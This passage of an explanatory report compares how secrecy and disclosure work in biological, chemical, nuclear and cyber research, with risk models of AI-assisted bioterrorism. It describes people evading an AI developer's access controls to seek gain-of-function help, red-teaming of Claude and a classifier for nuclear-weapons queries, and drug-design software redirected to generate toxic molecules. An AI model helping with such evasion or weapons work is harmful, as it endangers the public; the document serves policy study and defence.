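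The policy gave the government until October 2026 to set up the review body, funding agencies until November to issue guidance, and research institutions until January 2027 to form their own review committees. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the suspension affects 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

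The same article quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, saying that this policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology objects that it will impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy is vague and the penalty is five years without funding, so a researcher who can't tell whether the ban covers a study has good reason to pick another topic. Counts of refused studies will not include those that were never proposed.

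The ban does not cover privately funded work at institutions that take no federal money, and it has little effect on research that other countries fund themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in two of these cases, researchers had sought help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that states of concern are linked to significant dual-use research, not as a sign of imminent attacks, and said that the people involved routinely evade its access controls.

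### Esvelt's argument and the end of DEEP VZN

US policy concentrates on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks identifying a dangerous virus that already exists in nature can be just as hazardous. Thousands of people have the training to work with viruses. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a 2022 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Esvelt argues that the world's main protection from the few who might want to start a pandemic is that nobody knows which unfamiliar viruses could cause one. Good public evidence that a particular virus could cause a pandemic would permanently remove that protection.

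One argument against restricting research on pathogen properties is that surveillance and vaccine development depend on it. Health agencies with limited money need to know which animal viruses to watch, and vaccine developers need to know where to start. Earlier research on related coronaviruses, for example, helped scientists design COVID-19 vaccines within weeks.

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *r* be the chance per year that a virus causes a pandemic naturally, and *b* the share of the harm that people could prevent by preparing for it. Let *n* be the number of people who could misuse the finding, and *q* the chance per year that any one of them does so successfully. If *L* is the harm from an unprepared pandemic, then

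expected harm if nobody identifies the virus = *r* × *L*

expected harm if somebody publishes the finding = (*r* + *n* × *q*) × (1 − *b*) × *L*

Suppose, with invented figures, that *r* is 1 in 10,000, that *n*, the number of people who could misuse the finding, is 5,000, and that preparation would prevent half the harm. If *q* is 1 in 10 million, publication triples the expected harm. If *q* is 1 in 100 million, publication reduces it by a quarter. Nobody can estimate *q* precisely enough to distinguish these values, especially because it includes the chance that a release would start an epidemic at all. AI could reverse the second result by increasing *n*. If *n* rose to 50,000, publication would triple the expected harm even with the lower value of *q*.

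Esvelt also thinks that *b* is smaller than virologists suppose. Researchers can't run a full trial of how well a vaccine protects people from a virus that isn't yet infecting anyone, so an early warning may save less time than it seems. Esvelt would rather spend the money on defences that work without knowing the virus in advance, such as better protective equipment and monitoring that can detect any unusual pathogen as it spreads. These would help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks, but they would not replace vaccines, which have to be designed against a particular pathogen.

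In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million project led by Washington State University to look for unknown viruses in wild animals in several countries and assess which might threaten people. Supporters hoped to find the next pandemic virus before it reached humans and to strengthen local laboratories. Esvelt thought the greatest danger was that the project might succeed in identifying such a virus. USAID quietly ended the project in 2023.

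Critics also had objections other than Esvelt's, so this was not clearly a victory for his argument. Field workers might have caught a virus while collecting samples, or one might have escaped from a laboratory. Some virologists also doubted that the programme would be much use. Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen had argued in *Nature* in 2018 that surveys of animal viruses would do little to predict pandemics, and that it would be better to monitor people where new diseases tend to emerge. If they are right, *b* is small for reasons unrelated to secrecy, and the programme was a poor investment even if *q* is close to zero.

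Esvelt's argument seems strongest for viruses that have never infected a person, because the benefits of knowing about them are remote and the knowledge can't be taken back. It is weaker for a virus like H5N1, which health agencies already track and which could cause a pandemic naturally. Even the NSABB's six dissenters accepted that the H5N1 data might be useful eventually.

### Viral data and biological AI models

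Biological AI models learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, whereas language models such as Claude or GPT learn mostly from text. Biologists use biological models to predict what a molecule will do or to design a new one. Developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so some have tried to limit what their biological models learn.

EvolutionaryScale removed millions of viral sequences from the training data of its protein model ESM3. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale told the National Academies workshop on computational biology that this had largely preserved the model's usefulness but made it worse at some tasks involving viruses. Many researchers use such models to study viruses and develop vaccines, so the removal made ESM3 less useful to them. Sofroniew called the choice cautious and said the company would keep considering whether to include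 such sequences in future models.

The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that the model then did poorly on tests involving viruses that infect humans. This drop in performance limits both misuse and legitimate research. Benchmarks that measure how well a model predicts viral behavior can't show whether the drop hinders vaccine designers more than attackers.

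Leaving data out of one model also does little if the data remain easy to get. Some of the same researchers found that further training on human viruses improved Evo 2's performance on them. Their February 2026 paper therefore proposes controls on the data themselves, with five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest level would cover the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. Higher levels would add progressively stricter conditions, such as identity checks, download limits, and logs of who had used which data. The most sensitive data would stay inside a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system where approved scientists run their code and can take out only results that have been checked. A model trained there on highly hazardous data could not be taken out in its raw form.

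The controls would apply only to newly created data, because nobody can retrieve what is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives. They also think the controls would help open science, because releasing a model openly would be less worrying if people who downloaded it could not easily add the most sensitive data.

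The levels rest on the assumption that a model needs closely related data to acquire an ability. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong. Some existing models make useful predictions about viruses from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels are meant to protect. If larger models can do more of this, the restrictions would burden legitimate researchers and add little protection. Bloomfield and colleagues call their categories preliminary and want experiments that train models with and without particular datasets and measure the difference in ability. Those experiments would create an information hazard, because they would show which data contribute most to dangerous abilities. Even a public scheme for sorting data by sensitivity gives some guidance to anyone looking for sensitive data.

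People would also have to decide which data belong at which level, and they may disagree. Sofroniew said that EvolutionaryScale's outside reviewers had agreed fairly easily, perhaps because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience had the opposite experience with the protein study mentioned earlier. The team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied, so the most cautious reviewers had the most influence. Committees that worked this way would probably push data towards the stricter levels over time.

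### Predictions that nobody may test

Biologists normally check a model's predictions by making the molecule or organism and testing it. Héctor García Martín, who proposed at the workshop that government facilities run some risky experiments, worried that if biosecurity concerns prevent laboratory work on certain designs, developers can't correct a model's mistakes about them. Its predictions would then become less reliable in the area where errors matter most. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, identifies a shortage of laboratory data on what biological sequences do as one of the main barriers to better models, so the missing experiments hold back both dangerous and defensive uses.

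A model's error rate also remains unknown, because nobody is allowed to run the tests that would measure it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 out of 10,000 animal viruses could cause a pandemic, and that a model correctly flags nine of them. If it also flags 5% of the harmless viruses, it produces about 500 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of its warnings are right. If it flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones, nearly half of its warnings are right. Health agencies would want to act on the second list and could mostly ignore the first. An attacker would also find the second list far more useful, so a committee deciding whether to publish a model's list would need to know its error rate.

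Developers can measure errors on harmless viruses and assume the error rate is the same for dangerous ones. EvolutionaryScale does something similar when it evaluates its models on what Sofroniew called peaceful proxy tasks. This extrapolation has the same weakness as the one from the Active Site trial to a real attack.

Government laboratories could in principle run the tests and give developers only an overall accuracy figure. But a facility that secretly makes dangerous organisms to check predictions may look like a weapons programme to other countries, even if its purpose is defensive. *One Study, Two Paths* warned in 2012 that classifying such research could undermine cooperation under the Biological Weapons Convention. A more immediate obstacle is the July 2026 policy, whose funding ban covers scientists at federal laboratories as well as universities. A project critical to national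 security can get a faster review, but the reviewers still have to make sure that it isn't the prohibited kind. García Martín made the proposal in 2025, before this policy, and the government now could not fund any tests that fall within the ban, even in its own facilities.

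## How secrecy differs in chemical, nuclear and cyber research

The US government controls dangerous pathogen research mainly by deciding what to fund, and leaves most publication decisions to researchers and journals. Other fields handle secrecy differently, depending on who decides what stays secret, how long the information remains dangerous, and whether publishing it lets defenders remove the danger. The table gives typical answers. It separates ordinary software flaws from cryptographic weaknesses because software flaws are much easier to fix.

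| Field | Who decides | How long the hazard lasts | Does disclosure help defenders remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Researchers and journals, with some government advice | Indefinitely | A little; treaty bodies can add a chemical to their control lists |
| Nuclear | The government, by law | Decades | Hardly; safety depends more on guarding materials |
| Cyber: software flaws | Whoever finds the flaw, under agreed deadlines | Until users install a fix | Usually |
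| Cyber: weak cryptography | The finder, often with a government | Years | Yes, but slowly |
| Biological | Researchers, funders and journals | Usually indefinitely | Sometimes, after months or years |

### A chemical warning without the details

In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, asked a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to give a conference talk on how AI for drug discovery could be misused. The company's researchers had never considered the question. They set their software to design toxic molecules instead of medicines, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 that met their criteria. These included the nerve agent VX, many other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than the known ones. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi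 and Sean Ekins reported this in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022.

The team kept details of the approach out of print but let the journal's reviewers see them. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that Spiez Laboratory approved the manuscript before the team submitted it, and that the editor and reviewers then cut more material after the team's own removals. Publication took five months, and the journal accidentally released the paper before telling the team. Everyone seems to have acted responsibly, but they were making up the procedure as they went along.

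Readers could reasonably conclude that such software is easy to redirect, but not that the new molecules were as toxic as predicted, because nobody had made or tested any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, makes this distinction clearly. The software also rediscovered known weapons, which is some evidence that its predictions were sound. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the team was looking for nerve agents.

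The main dispute was over how much this would help an attacker. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons "unreasonable" because so many already exist. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, called the result a wake-up call but noted that an attacker would find it easier to make a known agent than to work out how to make a new one. Their paper came from Spiez Laboratory and ETH Zurich, and one of them, Invernizzi, had also co-written the original paper.

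Publishing the missing details would have done little to settle this. Other researchers could have repeated the computation, but the critics doubted that it mattered, not that it worked. Testing whether it mattered would require making the molecules, which raises the same legal and ethical problems as building a biological weapon to test a chatbot.

Withholding the details also did not limit attention. Ekins lists coverage in the *Economist*, the *Washington Post* and many other outlets, invitations from the White House and from the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a call from the FBI. The publicity made policymakers take the problem seriously, but Ekins still asks whether the paper should have been published. If known agents are easier to make, the attention hazard was probably small, because anyone the paper inspired would have chosen a harder route.

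Leaving sensitive data out of training may work less well for chemical models than it did for the genome model Evo 2. Campbell, Herington and White (2026) found in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* that models could still extrapolate to sensitive chemical data omitted from training. Adding random errors to the sensitive part of the data worked better, because it made the models' predictions there more erratic and weakened the patterns they learned. Toxicologists using the same data for legitimate work would also get worse predictions.

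Defenders benefit somewhat from learning of a new chemical threat. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon, even a new one, but its inspection system relies on lists of specific chemicals. Member states can add a chemical to these lists, which makes it easier to police but no less toxic. The process is slow. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, additions covering the Novichok family took more than two years to come into force.

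### Nuclear information that is secret from its creation

In the United States, information normally becomes classified only if the government owns, produces or controls it and an official decides that releasing it would damage national security. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes an exception for nuclear information. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because, in principle, it is secret as soon as somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document.

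It is unclear how far the government could enforce this against a private citizen. In 1979 it got an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb by a writer who had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the restriction was constitutional.

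A language model might combine public facts into something that the law counts as Restricted Data. An AI developer's staff without security clearances would not know whether the answer was correct, and they might break the law by sharing it with someone who could check it. Developers therefore need the government's help to test what a model knows about nuclear weapons, whereas they can hire virologists to grade a biology test.

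Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA began red-teaming Claude in April 2024, and Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in a top secret environment. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.

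Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones, and announced it in August 2025. Because Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations and NNSA couldn't share classified material, they tested the classifier on artificial prompts that Anthropic generated from NNSA's examples. They used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA then checked that the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.

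Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Readers can work out from these figures roughly how many of the prompts were harmful. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and made no other mistakes, and its mistakes came to 3.8% of the total. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful,

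0.052 × *h* = 0.038

so *h* is about 73%. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Having no false alarms among 80 prompts is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters because very few real conversations are attempts to build a nuclear weapon. If 1 in 10,000 were, and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of its real traffic, some conversations about news from the Middle East were wrongly flagged. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations together, classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

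Outsiders can do this arithmetic, but neither they nor Anthropic can check whether NNSA chose the right signs. If the list omitted an important kind of question, the test prompts would probably have omitted it too, and the classifier would still have scored 94.8%. Only people with access to the classified material could notice the gap, so Anthropic and outsiders alike have to trust the government, whereas in biology outsiders usually have to trust the developer.

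Nuclear secrets can remain dangerous for decades, and publishing one does not help anyone remove the danger. But even if a design leaks, building a weapon still requires fissile material, which is very hard to produce and which governments and international inspectors monitor.

### Software flaws and disclosure deadlines

Software makers can usually fix a flaw once they know about it. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes the details. Anthropic describes a convention of publishing 90 days after discovery or, if a fix comes sooner, about 45 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it.

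Researchers who follow this convention may publish once the deadline passes, even if nobody has fixed the flaw. Without a deadline, a company could ignore the report indefinitely, and its users would be safe only until somebody else found the same flaw.

AI has made that more likely. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026) announced that the company would cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027. The company reasoned that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Suppose a flaw has a 5% chance each month of being rediscovered. The chance that it stays private for three months is then 0.95³, or 86%. If AI raises the monthly chance of rediscovery to 30%, the chance that the flaw stays private for three months falls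 to 34%, but the chance that it stays private for one month is still 70%.

Maintainers are not fixing flaws as fast as they are reported. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for 629 of them, about 12%, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). It had also let some of its own deadlines pass without publishing, and it gave the maintainers of those projects another 30 days. It will negotiate separate timetables for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard that many products share. Shorter deadlines may let attackers read about more unpatched flaws, so the change makes sense only if attackers would soon have found many of those flaws anyway.

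### How a hash commits a researcher to a hidden finding

Until a disclosure deadline passes, readers must take claims about unpublished flaws largely on trust. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes some of them only vaguely, but includes a cryptographic hash for each withheld document it mentions.

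A hash function *H* turns a document *d* of any length into a short code of fixed length,

*c* = *H*(*d*)

The function *H* always produces the same code from the same document, and changing a single comma produces a completely different code. The researcher publishes the code, *c*, now and keeps the document, *d*, secret. Once the flaw is safe to discuss, the researcher publishes *d*, and anyone can compute *H*(*d*) and check that it matches *c*.

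Publishing *c* doesn't help an attacker, because nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the document. The researcher also can't swap in a different document later, because finding two documents with the same code is infeasible. Carlini and colleagues used a version of the SHA-3 function that produces 224-bit codes, for which finding such a pair would take around 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, attempts. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

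A hash doesn't prove that the hidden file contains a real flaw. As Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, the file could be empty, and readers can't check until they see it. A dishonest researcher could also hash many guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. A hash can also fail to hide a short document. If a developer published the hash of a file containing only a whole-number uplift score from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. The usual solution is to add a long random string to the file before hashing it.

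Anthropic's dashboard makes that last trick harder. It lists 7,349 hashes, and Anthropic labels the entries it withdraws but leaves them on the list. Each entry starts with only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity after it reports the flaw, and the project's name once the disclosure window closes. The date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared, so an outsider needs an archived copy of the page as proof of timing.

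Outsiders have already used the list to criticise the company. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted about 1,654 findings marked as duplicates, 419 withdrawn and only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic's figure for fixed findings is 629, so the two are probably counting different things. But there is at least a public list to argue from, and none exists for unpublished uplift studies.

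### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Developers sometimes publish weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason to delay publication. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack because the code recovers keys from a weaker version of the scheme within hours. The AES result was a subtler speed-up that took more expert attention to check.

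On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems "currently in use", but it did not name the systems. Two days earlier Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the algorithms meant to replace today's, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the NSA was referring to that attack.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) answered this question the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, concerned other algorithms now in use, and posed no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, but he would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

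Anthropic and OpenAI then issued a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries.

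The NCSC's confirmation is valuable because the agency has expertise and had no product to promote. But it is not fully independent, because the NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA. The companies' statement contains no hash either, so outsiders cannot use it later to check what each company knew in December.

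Defenders can switch to the post-quantum standards without knowing what is wrong with the old algorithms, so the missing details matter less to them. About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption. The warning gave organisations that had not yet switched a reason to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, but Whitehouse said organisations should stop treating it as optional.

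Still, a vague warning has drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. The announcement was also an attention hazard, because other laboratories learned from it that there was something to find and that AI could find it. Two companies had already done so separately, so the secret may not last long, which is a good reason to warn defenders early. And replacing an algorithm cannot protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and may later be able to read.

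### Why biological hazards are the hardest

A disclosure deadline works for software because it puts pressure on a company that can fix the flaw. Threatening to publish in 90 days would not get a vaccine made in that time. Some biosecurity flaws can be patched, such as a gap in the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. But a finding about what a pathogen can do usually can't be patched, and it stays useful to an attacker at least until most people have some protection.

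COVID-19 showed that a published genetic sequence can be used to rebuild a virus long before it leads to an authorised vaccine. Scientists published the virus's sequence in January 2020, and vaccine developers started work almost at once. Brackmann and colleagues note that researchers in Switzerland had a reconstructed virus in their laboratory 33 days after the data became available. The first vaccine to go through a full trial was authorised after about eleven months, which was exceptionally fast. Publication was clearly right because the virus was already spreading. For a virus that isn't spreading, publication could give an attacker the same head start with much less benefit. Brackmann and colleagues add that reconstruction matters for misuse only when it is easier than obtaining the natural virus, or when someone wants to alter it.

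Nuclear-style secrecy would not transfer well to biology either. Thousands of laboratories around the world need facts about pathogens to develop treatments, and a law that made those facts secret from the moment they were discovered would stop much of that work in any country that enforced it. If the secret got out, governments would also have no scarce material to guard, because pathogens reproduce.

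The cryptography warning comes closest to what biosecurity needs, because defenders could act on it without learning the secret. They could do so because a replacement that did not depend on the details was ready. The equipment and monitoring that Kevin Esvelt recommends would play a similar role in biology. Until they are widespread, most defenders will be able to do little with a warning that leaves out the pathogen, and naming it may help an attacker for years.

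## Which numbers in a risk estimate secrecy keeps uncertain

A risk estimate needs a number for every step between a person's motive and a death toll, including the steps that nobody may test or discuss in public. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report published by the AI governance non-profit GovAI, is one of the few public attempts to supply all of these numbers. It is unusually explicit about which numbers rest on private evidence, so readers can work out roughly how much of the uncertainty would disappear if that evidence were made public.

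### A model with six parameters

Righetti considers one kind of attack, in which a lone actor makes and releases a virus that goes on to kill more than 10,000 people. A lone actor here is an individual or a group of up to five who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. The model leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. It multiplies six parameters:

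expected deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*

- *A* is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try.
- *L*, laboratory success, is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
- *O*, operational success, is the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police.
- *R*, the attempt rate, is the chance per year that such a person tries, which means putting in at least a month of effort.
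- *E* is the chance that a release causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.
- *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti puts the baseline risk of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI crosses two thresholds and nobody adds new safeguards, the risk rises to 1.0% a year (0.15% to 13%) and the median estimate of yearly deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000. AI crosses the first threshold if, in a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus of a specified complexity. It crosses the second if a panel of experts rates attack plans written with AI as satisfactory.

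Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong track records then made their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% a year (0.01% to 1%) without the extra AI help and 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) with it. For the experts alone, the medians were 0.2% and 0.6%. All eleven had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers and reasoning, so their agreement supports those numbers less than independent estimates would.

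### Working the baseline by hand

The model treats three groups separately because they differ so much in size and skill. These are Righetti's central values, with the products worked out:

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
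| People who could succeed | 20,000 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Releases per year | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |

The last row adds up to 0.0087 releases a year, or about one every 115 years. If each release has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, the annual risk is 0.17%. Righetti's 0.15% comes from 100,000 simulations with varying parameters, so a small difference is unsurprising.

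The report's summary table labels the operational row as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", which would make it a failure rate, but it is a success rate in the text and a more detailed table. The annual risk happens to be about 0.17% either way. The number of capable people, calculated from the detailed table's values, is about 98,000 if the row is a success rate and about 230,000 if it is a failure rate. Righetti reports 89,000, which is closer to the first figure, so the label is almost certainly a mistake. The report also gives three different central values for graduates' operational success (26%, 33% and 50%), but switching between them only moves the baseline from 0.16% to 0.20%.

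The attempt rate for PhDs matters much more. PhDs account for about 70% of the baseline risk, largely because Righetti assumes that they are ten times as likely to try as science graduates. If the two groups were equally likely to try, the baseline would fall to 0.065%. Righetti reasons that people who know the field are more aware of the option, and that people who expect to succeed are more willing to start. Four reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalised, and two argued the opposite.

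### How much of the AI effect a trial could measure

In the AI scenario, Righetti raises graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%, which is what the imagined trial would show. The other changes are judgements about what would follow. PhDs' laboratory success doubles to 40%, everyone else's rises to 1%, and the attempt rate doubles among graduates and everyone else, because more people might try something that looked achievable. Multiplying the central values one change at a time gives:

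| Change | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.17% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.57% |
| PhDs and everyone else improve too | 0.81% |
| Attempt rates double among graduates and everyone else | 1.38% |

The total is somewhat above Righetti's simulated 1.0%, but the proportions are informative. Only a third of the increase comes from what the trial would measure, while nearly half comes from the doubled attempt rates, which uplift studies don't measure.

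Operational success doesn't change in this scenario, although one of the two thresholds is about operational planning. Righetti assumes that AI would help people with planning, but that the extra people who got through the laboratory stage would be less capable on average, and that these effects cancel. That is plausible, but it means the model has no number for how much a satisfactory attack plan would help an attacker.

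In the model, a large uplift in the laboratory produces a smaller rise in risk. If AI multiplied graduates' laboratory success by five and changed nothing else, the annual risk would rise from 0.17% to 0.33%, slightly less than double. Parry and colleagues got almost the same result from forecasters, who roughly doubled their estimates of outbreak risk after imagining a trial with a fivefold uplift. The match may be partly luck, since the forecasters' estimates also included laboratory accidents.

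### Why each parameter is uncertain

A parameter can be uncertain because the evidence is secret, collecting evidence would be unethical, the events are too rare to count, or few people have studied the question. The table gives Righetti's 90% ranges for science graduates, the group whose ability AI changes most in the model. The width is the top of the range divided by the bottom, and the last column is a judgement based on what Righetti discloses about the evidence.

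| Parameter | 90% range | Width | Main reason for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10–40 million | 4-fold | Ordinary lack of study |
| Laboratory success | 0.1–4% | 40-fold | Ethical limits |
| Operational success | 10–70% | 7-fold | Secrecy |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.003–0.3 | 100-fold | Rarity, then secrecy |
| Chance of an epidemic | 10–40% | 4-fold | Ethical limits and secrecy |
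| Deaths in an epidemic | 0.1–10 million | 100-fold | Rarity |

**Number of people.** Governments publish good statistics on degrees and wealth, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about questions anyone could study, such as how to extend American figures to the rest of the world. But Righetti estimated about 100,000 PhDs from public data, then raised the model's figure to 150,000 after a comparison with private sources, which the published appendix redacts. That adjustment alone raises the baseline risk from 0.13% to 0.17%.

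**Laboratory success.** When Righetti wrote the report, no public study had measured how well non-experts perform laboratory tasks. Active Site later measured a 6.6% success rate in its internet group, but only on harmless tasks. Ethical limits on testing harmful ones will keep this parameter uncertain even if researchers publish every trial in full.

It also depends on patience as well as skill. Righetti's rule of thumb is that the share of attackers still trying after *t* months is 1/*t*, so a third are left after three months and a twelfth after a year. In a survey that Righetti drew on, the median respondent gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of success with three months of effort, 3.5% with six months and 7% with twelve. If people who stop partway through an interval get the chance from its start, overall success is

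(1/3 − 1/6) × 0.8% + (1/6 − 1/12) × 3.5% + 1/12 × 7% = 1.0%

which matches the model's central value. More than half of the successes come from the one person in twelve who persists for a year. Trial volunteers can't reveal how many attackers would do that, so Righetti looked at 27 past terrorist plots and, as a sanity check, at how long people stick to diets and New Year's resolutions.

Secrecy has its clearest effect on estimates of operational success. Righetti mentions private red-team studies of one safeguard and omits details about another obstacle because they are sensitive. When a survey asked about a single operational step, the median expert thought about 10% of science graduates would manage it, but a large cluster of experts gave far higher figures, and some of them cited the private studies. Some of this disagreement would probably disappear if all the experts could read the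 same reports, but the public can't tell how much.

The **attempt rate** is the weakest number in the model. Righetti compared several kinds of evidence, including recorded attempts to get unconventional weapons, plots against American presidents, and surveys of extreme beliefs. The estimates run from 0.00002 attempts per million people per year to about 0.1, and some survey answers went as high as 100. Righetti thought the people who gave the highest answers had probably misread the question. The estimate chosen in an appendix to the report is one attempt per billion people per year, a thirtieth of the main model's value for science graduates. If that rate is used for graduates and everyone else, and doubled as before when AI helps, the risk in the AI scenario falls from 1.4% to 0.3% a year.

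Rarity is the main problem, but secrecy makes it worse because the authorities don't announce every plot they stop. The public record contains about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti they believed the true figure was more than ten a year, over 30 times higher. If the model's attempt rates were too low by the same factor, the baseline risk would be about 5% a year. That is an extreme case, since Righetti already allows for some missing records and ricin is a very different weapon.

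In the model, multiplying the number of people in each group by the group's attempt rate gives about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, nearly all of which fail. A database of unconventional weapons that Righetti used lists only 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins, or about 0.4 a year, and most of those people weren't trying to start an epidemic. Either most attempts leave no public trace or the model's attempt rates are too high. Intelligence agencies may know which, and Righetti expects them to have more options than outsiders for narrowing the estimate.

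**Chance of an epidemic.** Righetti deliberately says less about this parameter than about the others, bases it largely on private conversations with experts, and offers further details only to some decision-makers on request. The 20% estimate is a rounded product of three judgements, 40% × 50% × 80%, the first of which is the chance that any known design could cause an epidemic. Nobody can safely test that, and the US funding ban of July 2026 may stop some of the research that would inform it.

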